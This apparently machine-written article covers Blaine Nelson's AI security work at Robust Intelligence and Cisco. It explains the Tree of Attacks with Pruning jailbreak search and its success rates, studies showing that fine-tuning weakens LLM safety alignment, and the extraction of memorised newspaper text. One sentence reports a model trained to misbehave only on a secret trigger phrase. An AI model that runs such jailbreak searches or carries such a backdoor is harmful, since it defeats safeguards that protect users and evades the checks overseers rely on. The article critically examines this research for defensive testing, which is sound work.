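# Blaine Nelson's AI security work at Robust Intelligence and Cisco

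## Nelson's role at Robust Intelligence and the company's products, 2021 to 2024

Blaine Nelson is a computer scientist who helped to found adversarial machine learning, the study of how to attack and defend systems that learn from data. His early work in the field was on spam filters and intrusion detectors. In April 2021 he joined Robust Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up that sold software for testing and protecting other companies' AI models, and he moved to Cisco when it bought the start-up in 2024. By the end of 2023 he was co-writing research on how to defeat the safeguards of large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Robust Intelligence was then selling tests and filters for the same weaknesses.

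In a company interview, Robust Intelligence's *Blaine Nelson* (2021), Nelson recalled that as a second-year graduate student at Berkeley he had worked on an email virus detector so naive that anyone could break it. A classmate then proposed a project on how to judge the security of a learning algorithm, which led to *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006). The paper classified attacks by whether the attacker corrupts the training data or only probes the finished system, whether the attack aims at one particular input or at any input that works, and whether the goal is to slip something past the system or to cause so many errors that its owners switch it off. The group was early but not first, since researchers had already shown in 2004 that a few altered words could carry spam past a simple filter. Nelson's 2010 doctoral dissertation, *Behavior of Machine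 Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, argued that attackers can turn a learning system into a liability, and that careful analysis of the threats can limit the damage. In 2012, during postdoctoral work in Germany, he published a paper with Battista Biggio and Pavel Laskov on poisoning, the planting of bad examples in training data. Ten years later it won a prize for lasting impact from ICML, the machine-learning conference, according to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022). By then he had left academic research. Cisco's staff biography, *Blaine Nelson*, says he worked in Google's fraud detection group from 2014 to 2016 and on its counter-abuse team from 2016 to 2021, building models and the infrastructure to run them at scale.

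### His job and his views in 2021

The September 2021 interview is the fullest public account of what Nelson did at the start-up. His title was Principal Machine Learning Engineer, but Robust Intelligence said that, five months after joining, he was working on backend engineering, mostly making sure the company's technology would run in customers' production systems. He spent about half of each day writing code and documents and much of the rest in meetings. The company also called him one of its "leads and project managers". None of the work described in the interview was attack research.

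Nelson thought such a product was needed for three reasons. Some problems, he said, can be solved by an exact method, such as an algorithm that finds the shortest route between two cities. Machine learning is for problems without an exact method, and he saw "a lot of alchemy" in it because people often cannot tell how well the finished model meets their goal. He also thought that "we're over-reliant on machine learning technologies as a type of magic". The third reason is known mainly from the interviewer's paraphrase. More data makes a model better, but it is hard to know whether the model improved in the way its builders intended or only scored higher than before, and even harder to see what it learned or where it is weak. Nelson called this an "overfitting" problem, though the term normally means that a model has fitted its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

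The interview is company publicity. It praises Nelson as one of the world's foremost researchers and presents his employer's product as the remedy for the faults he describes. He gives no measurements for any of these faults. Still, his concern is close to the one in his dissertation, which he wrote a decade before he had a product to promote. If he is right that a good score on clean test data does not reveal what a model has learned, someone has to test the model in other ways.

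### RIME, the early testing platform

The company's business was selling those other tests. Yaron Singer, a Harvard professor of computer science, and Kojin Oshiba, his former student, founded it in 2019. The most detailed history is Warner's *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, a favorable profile on the website of Sequoia, the company's first investor, though it includes some unflattering facts. Expedia became the first customer in September 2020 on the basis of a mock-up, before any product existed. Seven of the twelve staff later quit, discouraged that the company had won only one customer in a year and a half. Global Venturing, reporting the company's first public funding announcement, counted 10 clients and 15 staff. Perhaps most of those clients were on unpaid trials, since the two accounts are otherwise hard to reconcile.

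Nelson joined the company to work on its Robust Intelligence Model Engine, or RIME. The company's manual, *Product Overview*, describes two parts. The first, AI Stress Testing, ran hundreds of small tests before a customer put a model into use. The customer supplied data and could also provide access to the model, its past predictions and the correct answers. With access to the model, the software altered inputs slightly and checked how the outputs changed. Each test produced a severity measure that combined how much a fault harmed the model's performance with how often it appeared in the data.

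In its funding announcement, Robust Intelligence cited the example of fraud-detection models it had encountered that gave entirely different results depending on whether one text field was in capitals. The cause was inconsistent formatting across data sources, not an attack. A stress test can expose this fault by changing only the capitalization of that field.

RIME's second part was the AI Firewall, which sat between incoming data and the deployed model. It could flag a suspect data point, block it, or replace a bad value with an estimate, and it took its settings from the stress-test results. A slower mode checked logs of past predictions for gradual decline. The firewall was still being built in August 2021. An engineer working on it explained in Robust Intelligence's *Jerry Liu* (2021) that the software had to judge whether a data point was good or bad and tell the customer why. By December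 the company was offering the firewall to customers, and SiliconANGLE's *Tiger Global leads $30M round for AI reliability startup Robust Intelligence* (2021) named PayPal and Bosch as users of the platform.

All of this was for models that predict or classify. The manual's list of supported tasks includes regression, ranking, text classification and object detection, but not free text generation. In a later edition, Robust Intelligence added question answering, sorted the risks into security, ethical and operational ones, and let customers repeat the tests hourly, daily or weekly. The software needed only black-box access to a model, meaning the ability to send it inputs and read its outputs without seeing its internal parameters.

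### The turn to language models

In January 2023 a consulting firm was about to sign a seven-figure contract when it told Singer that its chief executive had come back from Davos talking about LLMs and doubted that the start-up's products were still relevant. Other customers froze their spending too. According to Warner, Singer asked Oshiba and two engineers to build a working LLM firewall within six weeks, and within six months the entire company was focused on the problem.

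No public record dates Nelson's own move to LLM research. If Warner's "entire company" is literally true, it happened by the summer of 2023. His publications fit that but do not narrow it down. dblp's *Blaine Nelson*, a bibliography last updated in June 2024, has no new work of his between 2017 and December 2023, when he appeared as fourth of seven authors on a paper about Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an automated method of attacking LLMs. (An entry from 2022 is a reposting of a 2015 paper.)

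The company could not simply apply RIME to chatbots, because an LLM can return any text, including text its developer never wanted, rather than a score that a tester can check against the truth, as with a fraud model. Developers try to prevent unwanted text with safety alignment, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give an answer this training should prevent. Customers can also accidentally weaken the training by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a smaller body of data for a particular use. Robust Intelligence ran into that problem in a pilot for its first paying generative-AI customer, and Nelson co-wrote a study of it in 2024.

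The company's answer, like RIME, had a testing half and a protective half. The testing half, AI Validation, automatically tested a model before and during use. It relied on red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. In algorithmic red-teaming, software, often another LLM, writes and scores the attacks. TAP was one of the techniques in the product. The protective half kept the name AI Firewall but now consisted of guardrails, which are filters outside the model's own training that check inputs or outputs and block some of them.

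### One application, from first test to retest

An insurer might want a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their policies. In this hypothetical example, which follows Robust Intelligence's descriptions of its products, the developers connect an existing LLM to a database of policy documents, so that the model receives each question together with the relevant passages. Robust Intelligence was selling protection for this kind of set-up by October 2023, when BigDATAwire's *Robust Intelligence and MongoDB Partner to Secure Generative AI and Enterprise Data* (2023) carried its announcement of a joint offering with the database company MongoDB.

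Testing starts when the developers enter the model in their internal registry. According to Robust Intelligence's *Identify model vulnerabilities with AI Validation*, the software scans the model's files for hidden malicious code, then sends the model thousands of inputs and analyses the answers under more than 150 security and safety categories. The categories fall into four groups: abuse, privacy, integrity and availability. For the insurer's chatbot, an abuse failure might be a violent or insulting reply, a privacy failure might be the leak of another customer's claim, and an integrity failure might be an invented policy clause. An availability failure occurs when requests tie up the system or run up its computing bill.

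The developers then get a report and a list of recommended guardrails. In the company's sample report, the top threats include leaks of sensitive information and prompt extraction, in which a user gets the model to reveal its developer's hidden instructions. The recommended rules include a filter for personal data and one for prompt injection, which is text that inserts an attacker's instructions into the model's input. The insurer turns these filters on when it deploys the chatbot. They don't change the model, so it still has every weakness the test found.

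From then on, the firewall checks each exchange twice. Datadog's *Robust Intelligence AI Firewall*, a guide to connecting the product with Datadog's monitoring software, describes a check of the user's prompt for injection, extraction and personal data, and a second check of the model's answer for false information, sensitive data and harmful content. If a customer asks for a neighbour's claim history, the first check may block the request, or the second may block the reply. An attacker may still find wording that neither filter recognises, and a customer who describes an assault in an injury claim may set off a filter for violence. A buyer would need to know how often each kind of error occurs, but Robust Intelligence gave neither rate in its product descriptions.

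Robust Intelligence regularly added new attacks to its test suite and ran them against models already in use, so a technique that became known in March could lead to a new guardrail on a chatbot deployed in January. The insurer could also store the firewall's logs and search them for attacks that show up only across many requests, such as attempts to copy a model by querying it repeatedly.

| Product | What it examines | Failures it is meant to catch |
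|---|---|---|
| RIME stress testing | A predictive model and its data, before use and later on a schedule | Oversensitivity to small input changes, biased or declining performance |
| AI Firewall in RIME | Data entering a predictive model in use | Malformed or unusual data likely to cause a wrong prediction |
| AI Validation | An LLM's files and its answers to test attacks | Malicious files, jailbreaks, data leaks, false or off-topic answers |
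| AI Firewall for LLMs | Each prompt and each answer in use | Prompt injection and extraction, exposure of personal data, false or harmful answers |

### Advertising claims

Manuals and integration guides are decent evidence of what the software was built to do, but the advertising claimed more. Cisco credits the start-up with "the industry's first AI Firewall", and Warner makes the same claim. However, a rival, Arthur (2023), launched what it called "the first firewall for large language models" on 4 May 2023. Robust Intelligence has the better case if the firewalls of 2021 count, since it offered one for predictive models well before Arthur's launch. It is unclear which company released an LLM firewall first, because Singer's six-week target was for a prototype and does not establish a release date.

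Other claims have less evidence behind them. In *Protect your AI applications with AI Firewall*, Robust Intelligence promised "the broadest coverage and the greatest performance of any guardrail offering" but published no comparison alongside the claim. Customer endorsements show that large firms used the software, and Expedia's vice-president of data science credited it with standardising the testing of hundreds of models, but none of the endorsements includes the number of attacks it stopped. In Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities*, Singer says his team pioneered both validation and guardrails. The article's writer discloses that she worked for him in 2021 and 2022.

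Robust Intelligence's firewall page listed the ICML Test of Time Award "for our work on data poisoning" among the company's research credentials. The award, given in 2022, was for a paper Nelson wrote with Biggio and Laskov in 2012, seven years before the company existed. Liechtenstein.li's *Test of Time Award goes to University of Liechtenstein researcher* (2022) listed only Nelson at Robust Intelligence, with Biggio at the University of Cagliari and Laskov at the University of Liechtenstein. The award is good evidence of Nelson's standing in the field, but it doesn't show how well the firewall worked.

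## Automated jailbreak testing with Tree of Attacks, December 2023

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), one of the attack methods in AI Validation, searches for jailbreaks without human help. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced it in December 2023. Five of the paper's authors worked at Robust Intelligence. Nelson was a co-author, but his place in the author list does not show what he contributed. TAP needs only black-box access to the target model, so it also works on commercial systems whose owners keep the weights secret.

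### How the search works

TAP uses two LLMs besides the target. An attacker model writes variants of a forbidden request, and an evaluator model assesses them. In the main experiments the attacker was Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), and the evaluator was GPT-4.

In each round, the attacker writes several variants of every remaining attempt. The evaluator discards variants whose request no longer matches the original. TAP sends the rest to the target, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search. If no answer scores 10, TAP keeps the highest-scoring attempts for the next round and gives the attacker a record of what it has already tried.

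The settings limit how many queries the target can receive. The attacker wrote 4 variants per attempt, TAP kept at most 10 attempts after a round, and the search ran for at most 10 rounds. Round one therefore sends up to 4 queries and round two up to 4 × 4 = 16. TAP keeps only 10 of those 16 attempts, so round three and each of the seven rounds after it send up to 10 × 4 = 40:

4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340 queries at most.

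Mehrotra and colleagues give a looser bound of 400 queries per request. The mean on GPT-4 Turbo was 22.5, including the requests on which TAP failed. Early successes explain part of the difference, but the mean was only 66.4 even on Llama-2-Chat-7B, where almost every search failed. The off-topic check must therefore have cut off most branches long before they reached the limit.

The design extends Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which Chao, Robey and colleagues had introduced two months earlier in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). In PAIR, the attacker repeatedly revises a single attempt after reading the target's last answer, and Chao and colleagues recommend running many short chains of revisions side by side. Mehrotra and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this method. The chains all start from the same point, so they tend to repeat each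 other's ideas, and most of the attempts drift off topic. Once an off-topic attempt was in the record, later attempts were also more likely to stray.

### Results on fifty requests

The main test used 50 requests for harmful information that Chao and colleagues had selected from AdvBench, a larger collection with many duplicates. The researchers used GPT-4 to determine which attacks had succeeded, and also rated the answers themselves. The results for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus come from a later version of the paper, because both models came out in 2024.

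| Target model | TAP, GPT-4's verdict | PAIR, GPT-4's verdict | TAP, authors' verdict | PAIR, authors' verdict | Mean queries, TAP / PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 44% | 76% | 58% | 22.5 / 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 78% | 88% | 62% | 16.2 / 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 24% | 42% | 22% | 116.2 / 55.0 |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 66.4 / 60.0 |

TAP scored higher than PAIR on all nine models tested and used fewer queries on six. The clearest exception was Claude 3 Opus, where TAP needed about twice as many. TAP could make up to 340 queries, while PAIR's limit appears to have been 60, because it averaged exactly 60 on Llama-2, where it failed on every request. The higher limit probably accounts for some of TAP's lead on Claude 3 Opus. It doesn't explain TAP's lead on GPT-4 Turbo as easily, because TAP averaged less than half as many queries as PAIR there.

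With Llama Guard, a filter model from Meta, screening GPT-4 Turbo's answers, TAP still succeeded on 80% of the requests.

Mehrotra and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, again with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. When the attacker wrote only one variant per attempt, success fell to 48%, even though they ran this version 40 times per request and counted the request as a success if any run worked. When they switched off the off-topic check, success fell to 72% and the mean number of queries rose to 55.4. They attribute this lower success rate to off-topic attempts, which can fill the ten places TAP keeps after each round and push out useful ones.

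The evidence for branching is strong, since the gap is 18 requests out of 50. The gap for the off-topic check is six requests and could be chance, but the check clearly saves queries.

### Sample size and the choice of judge

With only 50 requests, the margins of error are wide. TAP's 42 successes on GPT-4 Turbo give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 92%, and PAIR's 22 give about 31% to 58%, so TAP's lead on that model is unlikely to be luck if GPT-4's ratings are accurate. On GPT-4o the intervals overlap slightly. The intervals account only for chance and don't measure whether these 50 requests resemble what real attackers ask for.

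I'd be more worried about GPT-4's double role.

GPT-4 guided the search and judged whether it had succeeded. The search stopped at the first score of 10, even if that score was mistaken, and each further attempt added another chance of a mistake. Mehrotra and colleagues reported that GPT-4 had a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 0%. Chao and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 answers and found rates of 16% and 7%, respectively.

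The researchers' main reply is their own rating of the answers, made without knowing which method had produced each one. TAP stayed ahead on all nine models. Its lead on GPT-4 Turbo shrank from 40 points to 18, while its lead on GPT-4o grew from 16 to 26. Most of the change on GPT-4 Turbo came from PAIR, whose score rose from 44% to 58%. The raters must therefore have accepted at least seven answers that GPT-4 had rejected, which is hard to reconcile with a false-negative rate of zero. Perhaps they applied a broader standard than GPT-4's perfect 10. They were also judging their own method, and hiding its name only partly reduces the risk of bias.

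They also tested both methods on a second set of 123 requests, created after the first experiments so that it could not influence the design. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 85% of these and PAIR on 52%. This makes it less likely that the earlier results came from a lucky sample or from tuning the method to the first 50 requests. It doesn't settle the question of the judge, because GPT-4 scored this set too, and an LLM produced the new requests by varying the old ones.

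In a further experiment, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the evaluator cut TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 4%. The weaker evaluator kept reporting jailbreaks that had not happened, which ended the searches early. A test with a poor evaluator could therefore produce many false alarms and miss the real weaknesses.

### Llama-2's low score

TAP succeeded against Llama-2-Chat-7B on 4% of the 50 requests. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that needs the model's weights, succeeded on 54% of the same requests, according to figures that Mehrotra and colleagues took from Chao and colleagues. TAP's low success rate therefore does not show that the model is robust to attacks in general, which matters for Nelson's later work because a 2024 study he co-wrote used Llama-2 as a control.

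The 54% also depends on how the test is run. With a different set of 100 requests and Llama Guard as the judge, Chao and colleagues measured only 2% for GCG. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reported about 32%. It compared 18 attack methods, including TAP, on 33 models and found that none of the attacks worked well on every model, and that each model was vulnerable to at least one of them. Within a model family, larger models were no harder to break.

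Much of this variation comes from how researchers count successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested PAIR on Llama-2 with the same 50 requests that Mehrotra and colleagues had used for TAP. PAIR's success rate was 88% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, 60% when a trained classifier judged the answers, and 8% when an LLM judged whether they were specific and convincing. They also sent Llama-2 each request 100 times with no attack, and half of the requests drew at least one answer that the LLM judge rated harmful. Mehrotra and colleagues had set their target models, where possible, to give the same answer every time, so their test could not have revealed this weakness.

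In a similar experiment at Microsoft, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (*Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026) repeated 160 unaltered requests 50 times each on Llama-2 and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88%. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because they come from different judges and many of the 160 requests were fairly innocent. Still, Chouldechova and colleagues reasonably argue that a new attack that gets many tries should have to beat plain repetition with as many tries. They also show that a judge with 80% accuracy on each of two equally vulnerable models can score one at 46% and the other at 60% if it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

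### Tests of newer models, 2026

Newer models have replaced the ones tested in TAP's paper. In *TRAP*, Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh (2026) ran TAP as a baseline on seven later models, using all 520 AdvBench requests. TAP scored 31.9% on Mistral-7B, 25.2% on DeepSeek V3.2, 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0% on GPT-OSS-120B. It beat PAIR on every model where either worked. *TRAP*'s own automated method scored between 45.6% and 97.9% on the six models other than GPT-OSS-120B, so TAP's low scores on those six do not mean they were safe.

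That comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh did not give the methods equal numbers of queries and left the older ones at their original settings. When they rescored answers from two of the models with nine different judging procedures, no method came first under all of them. TAP also doesn't always beat PAIR. In tests for *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests about US crimes, PAIR produced high harmfulness scores on the small model Gemma-2B, while TAP barely changed them from the baseline.

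The largest of these tests on frontier models comes from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran TAP against three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of requests for Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% for Fable 5 and 8.75% for the newer Fable 5.1. An answer counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

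Franco used different requests, a stricter standard and a much smaller search, so the drop from 84% to under 9% cannot be read as a tenfold gain in safety. With 3 variants per attempt, 4 attempts kept and 3 rounds, the same arithmetic as before gives at most 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 queries, compared with 340. More rounds might not have added much, though, because over half of the successes on the two Fable models came in the first round.

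Fable 5's lower attack success rate also needs careful interpretation, because the model answered only 56% of the attempts across TAP and a simpler persuasion attack, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among answered TAP attempts, the success rates were close, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1's rate was somewhat higher, at 12.1%, but Franco had switched to a newer attacker model for that round, which may have raised it.

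The persuasion attack rewords a request once and uses no feedback from the target. It succeeded on 0.4% of requests to Fable 5 and 7.6% of those to Fable 5.1, a much larger difference than TAP found between them. A company that tested only with TAP would have missed most of that decline in resistance. Franco did not have people check a large number of the judges' verdicts. Franco also tested the models without the extra filters that companies may add when they deploy them, which would lower the success rates.

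## Studies of fine-tuning and memorised training data, 2024

Many companies fine-tune a model before using it. On 28 May 2024, Robust Intelligence (2024) announced an experiment showing that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety alignment. Nelson is the only named author of the full account, an article on Cisco's website, but he credits the work throughout to "our team", so others may have run the tests.

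### The fine-tuning experiment

The team compared Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, with three versions that Microsoft researchers had trained further for biomedicine, finance and law. Nelson picked Llama-2-7B as the control because it had proved well protected in the company's earlier jailbreak research, where TAP almost always failed against it. The team took its queries from a published collection of jailbreaks. It dropped those that asked for nothing harmful and those in encodings the Llama-2 models could not read well enough, which left 250.

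People rated each answer from 0 to 4 on three points: whether the model had understood the query, whether it complied, and whether a professional organisation releasing the model would consider the answer harmful. They rated understanding because a model that misreads a harmful request may give a harmless answer by accident.

| Measure | Llama-2-7B | The three tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean understanding | 3.93 | 3.80, 3.78, 3.78 |
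| Mean compliance | 0.54 | 1.66, 1.73, 1.72 |
| Mean harmfulness | 0.10 | 1.06, 1.05, 1.1 |
| Answers scoring above 1 for harmfulness | 1.6% | 26.4%, 26.8%, 27.6% |

Nelson did not say which model received which score, and his list of models describes the finance version twice and leaves out the law version. The control understood the queries slightly better than the tuned versions did, so misunderstanding does not explain its harmless answers.

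Meta released Llama-2-7B in a base version without safety alignment and a chat version with it. Nelson wrote only "Llama-2-7B" and did not say which version his team used as the control. The chat version is the right control because the Microsoft researchers developed the tuned models from it, according to the page that accompanies those models, AdaptLLM's *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Continual Pre-Training* (2023). The team probably did use the chat version, because its control scored 1.6% and the base version would probably have scored much higher. When Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, taught the base version to follow instructions without any safety examples, its harmfulness score was 63%.

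The tuned models differ from what a business would typically produce. *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension* (Cheng, Huang and Wei, 2023) describes a method closer to a second round of basic training. It takes a large body of text from one field, adds comprehension exercises to each passage, and mixes in general instructions from other datasets. Any of these ingredients could have weakened the refusals, and Nelson's comparison can't separate their effects. All three versions also went through the same procedure, so their nearly identical scores are closer to one finding than to three independent ones.

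AdaptLLM's sample code includes a standing instruction to give safe answers, which users are told not to change. Nelson did not report whether the team used that instruction or whether all four models received the same one.

### The "22 times" claim

Nelson's introduction describes the tuned models as "over 22 times more likely to produce a harmful response", and the press release repeats the figure. His own percentages give a smaller number. Out of 250 answers, 1.6% is 4 and 26.4% is 66, so the probability of a harmful answer rose by a factor of

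(66 ÷ 250) ÷ (4 ÷ 250) = 16.5.

For the other two versions, with 67 and 69 harmful answers, the factors are 16.8 and 17.3. The 22 comes from comparing odds, which divide the harmful answers by the remaining answers instead of by the total:

(66 ÷ 184) ÷ (4 ÷ 246) ≈ 22.1.

Odds and probabilities are almost the same for rare events, but harmful answers were no longer rare once they made up a quarter of the total. Nelson used the correct wording, "over 22 times greater odds", later in the article, but the press release has only the incorrect wording.

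The other headline figure, that tuned models were "more than 3 times more susceptible to jailbreak instructions", is a ratio of mean compliance scores (1.66 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 3.1), so it does not show that three times as many jailbreaks worked. A mean near 1.7 could come from full compliance with about four queries in ten or partial compliance with most of them.

All the ratios for harmful answers depend on the control model's four harmful answers. If the raters had marked eight, the factor of 16.5 would have dropped to about 8. The 95% confidence interval for that factor is roughly 6 to 45, but it assumes that the queries were independent, which is doubtful because the collection reuses the same techniques and goals. The absolute difference of about 25 extra harmful answers per 100 queries is more reliable and very unlikely to be due to chance. Biased ratings are harder to rule out because Nelson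 did not report how many people rated each answer or whether they knew which model had written it.

### Other studies of the same effect

Researchers had already published the danger when the press release called it "still unknown to many AI organizations". In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, which first circulated in 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a common set of everyday instructions and answers. They then sent it 330 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to rate the answers. The share of answers with the worst harmfulness rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Stanford HAI presented the findings in a January 2024 policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*.

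Qi and colleagues tuned the models themselves and gave each one the same standing instructions before and after tuning, so their study is better evidence that tuning causes the damage. Nelson's experiment adds human ratings and uses jailbreaks instead of plain requests. It also shows the problem in models that reputable researchers had released for others to use.

Later work by Hsiung and colleagues found that tuning does more harm when the tuning data resembles the model's earlier safety examples. They gave copies of a model safety examples that were either similar or dissimilar to the data later used for tuning. After tuning on Alpaca, the copy with similar examples had a harmfulness score of 44.7%, against 39.7% for the copy with dissimilar ones. When they also mixed a few safety examples into the tuning data, the scores were 27.7% and 17.3%. Even the copies with dissimilar examples lost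 much of their protection.

The size of the effect is also hard to measure. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tuned two small open-weight models, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the order of the data and other arbitrary choices. Harmfulness rose in every case, but one model complied with 73% to 82% of harmful requests depending on the seed. That nine-point range is far too small to account for Nelson's 25-point gap, but it makes the differences among his three tuned models meaningless.

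Fraser and colleagues also found an exception in OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which became less harmful after tuning through the company's own service, probably because OpenAI had added safeguards to the process. Nelson's claim that the phenomenon is "broadly applicable" is therefore better supported for open-weight models, which customers tune themselves, than for models whose developer controls the tuning.

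### Nelson's explanation

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from many options with different probabilities. Nelson compared an answer to a walk through these choices. He proposed that alignment makes walks that end in harmful answers less probable, but not impossible. Fine-tuning then changes the model's weights to favour new knowledge, with no guarantee of preserving the probabilities set by alignment. To use invented numbers, alignment might cut the chance that a model starts to comply with a harmful request from 60% to 1%, and fine-tuning on harmless medical abstracts could then raise it to 20%.

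Nelson called this a hypothesis, and his experiment did not test it. The team rated finished answers and did not examine the underlying probabilities. The results would look much the same if tuning had made the models more likely to follow any instruction.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave more direct evidence in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. In their tests, fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples raised the success rate of attacks from near zero to as much as 85.7%. They measured the signal at each layer of one model for words that begin a refusal and for words that begin a compliant answer. After tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended higher. They also swapped internal activity between the tuned and untuned versions and found that the late layers controlled whether the model refused. A few safety examples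 restored the refusals.

Guo and colleagues show that a model can still recognise a harmful request after tuning. This fits Nelson's picture of alignment as redirection, but his claim was that a model can still produce a harmful answer after alignment. Researchers have not agreed on a single cause. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposals, including that alignment affects only the first few words of an answer, that it depends on a small share of the weights, and that a model tends to revert to what it learned in its much larger original training.

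### His recommendations

Nelson recommended testing models continuously, including after fine-tuning, and adding a separate safety layer that tuning cannot affect. Robust Intelligence sold products for both, AI Validation and the AI Firewall, and the version of the article on Cisco's site ends with an invitation to book a demonstration.

The case for repeated testing is still strong. A company that relied on the original Llama-2's safety scores would have badly misjudged the tuned versions, and the results of Fraser and colleagues suggest that one test after tuning may not be enough. However, testing can miss deliberate tampering. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase, a change that a standard safety test would have missed. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary test requests and to 63.3% of those with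 the phrase.

Nelson argued for a separate filtering layer but had no data to support it. Tuning a model does not alter a filter that runs outside it, but the team did not put a filter in front of the tuned models and measure what got through. The filter that Mehrotra and colleagues had tried on GPT-4 Turbo did little to stop TAP.

He also left out a cheaper partial remedy, which is to include safety examples in the tuning data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 of them to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful answers 21.8% of the time after tuning, down from 31.8% without them. That is still about four times the 5.5% rate before tuning, so a customer would need other protection as well. But he should have mentioned the option to businesses deciding what to buy.

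### Extracting newspaper articles

Nelson was fifth of seven authors on *Extracting Memorized Training Data via Decomposition* (Su, Vellore and colleagues, September 2024), a study of memorisation, in which a model retains passages from its training data and can reproduce them word for word. The researchers tested two commercial models, which they called LLM-α and LLM-β without naming the vendors. The models tended to refuse or fail when asked for a whole article, so the researchers asked for small pieces and supplied some of the article's real text with each request.

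The researchers used 3,723 New York Times articles and 1,349 Wall Street Journal articles, all published before 2024. In the first round, they requested only the opening sentences of each article. In two further rounds, they focused on the articles that had produced matches, and in the last round they tried every sentence. LLM-α reproduced at least one exact sentence from 73 Times articles (2.0%) and 7 Journal articles (0.5%), and more than 20% of the sentences in 6 Times articles. LLM-β reproduced at least one exact sentence from 11 Times articles and 1 Journal article, and more than 20% of the sentences in 2 Times articles.

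A model can match text it has not memorised by guessing a predictable sentence or repeating a quotation that many outlets carried. Su and colleagues therefore ran the first round on 900 Times and 425 Journal articles from 2024, after both models' training cutoffs. The models could not have memorised these articles, so any matches should be false alarms. An exact match had to be the right sentence in the right place, while a near match could differ in about a tenth of its words and come from later in the article.

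| Model and newspaper | Exact matches, older articles | Exact matches, controls | Near matches, older articles | Near matches, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-α, Times | 18 (0.48%) | 0 | 23% | 18% |
| LLM-β, Times | 8 (0.21%) | 1 (0.11%) | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| LLM-α, Journal | 5 (0.37%) | 0 | 15% | 1.2% |
| LLM-β, Journal | 3 (0.22%) | 0 | 1.9% | 0% |

For LLM-α on the Times, near matches are poor evidence of memorisation. They appeared almost as often for articles the model could not have seen as for older ones, so most of them probably have some other cause. Exact matches are better evidence. None of the 900 articles the model could not have seen had one. If exact matches were as common among these as among the older articles, about four would be expected, and the probability of finding none would be only 1% or 2%.

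LLM-β showed the opposite pattern. Its near matches were about twelve times as common in the older Times articles as in the controls, but its exact matches were too few to tell the groups apart. Neither measure worked well for both models, at least on the Times articles.

The count of 73 comes from the last round, which had no controls, so nobody knows how many of the 73 sentences the model would have produced anyway. By then the researchers were trying more sentences per article and supplying more of the preceding text, which gave the model more chances to guess correctly. The sentences could also be as short as eight words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum for a claim of memorisation as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper adds that shorter matches can count together if a control shows how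 often they occur by chance.

The six Times articles with more than 20% of their sentences reproduced are much harder to explain without memorisation. Su and colleagues also checked whether the models could produce the articles' quotations from a summary alone. The models could do so for 45 of LLM-α's 146 final-round Times articles, but for none of those above 20%.

The study gives good evidence that at least one model had memorised a few articles, but weaker evidence that the method is a practical way to steal text. The researchers needed part of an article to get the next sentence, and in the last round they supplied everything that came before it. Someone trying to recover a confidential document would not usually have most of it already. Results also varied between attempts, and many articles that gave near matches in one round gave none in the next. Su and colleagues recommend guardrails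 as a short-term protection, but they did not test any.

### Memorisation in later models

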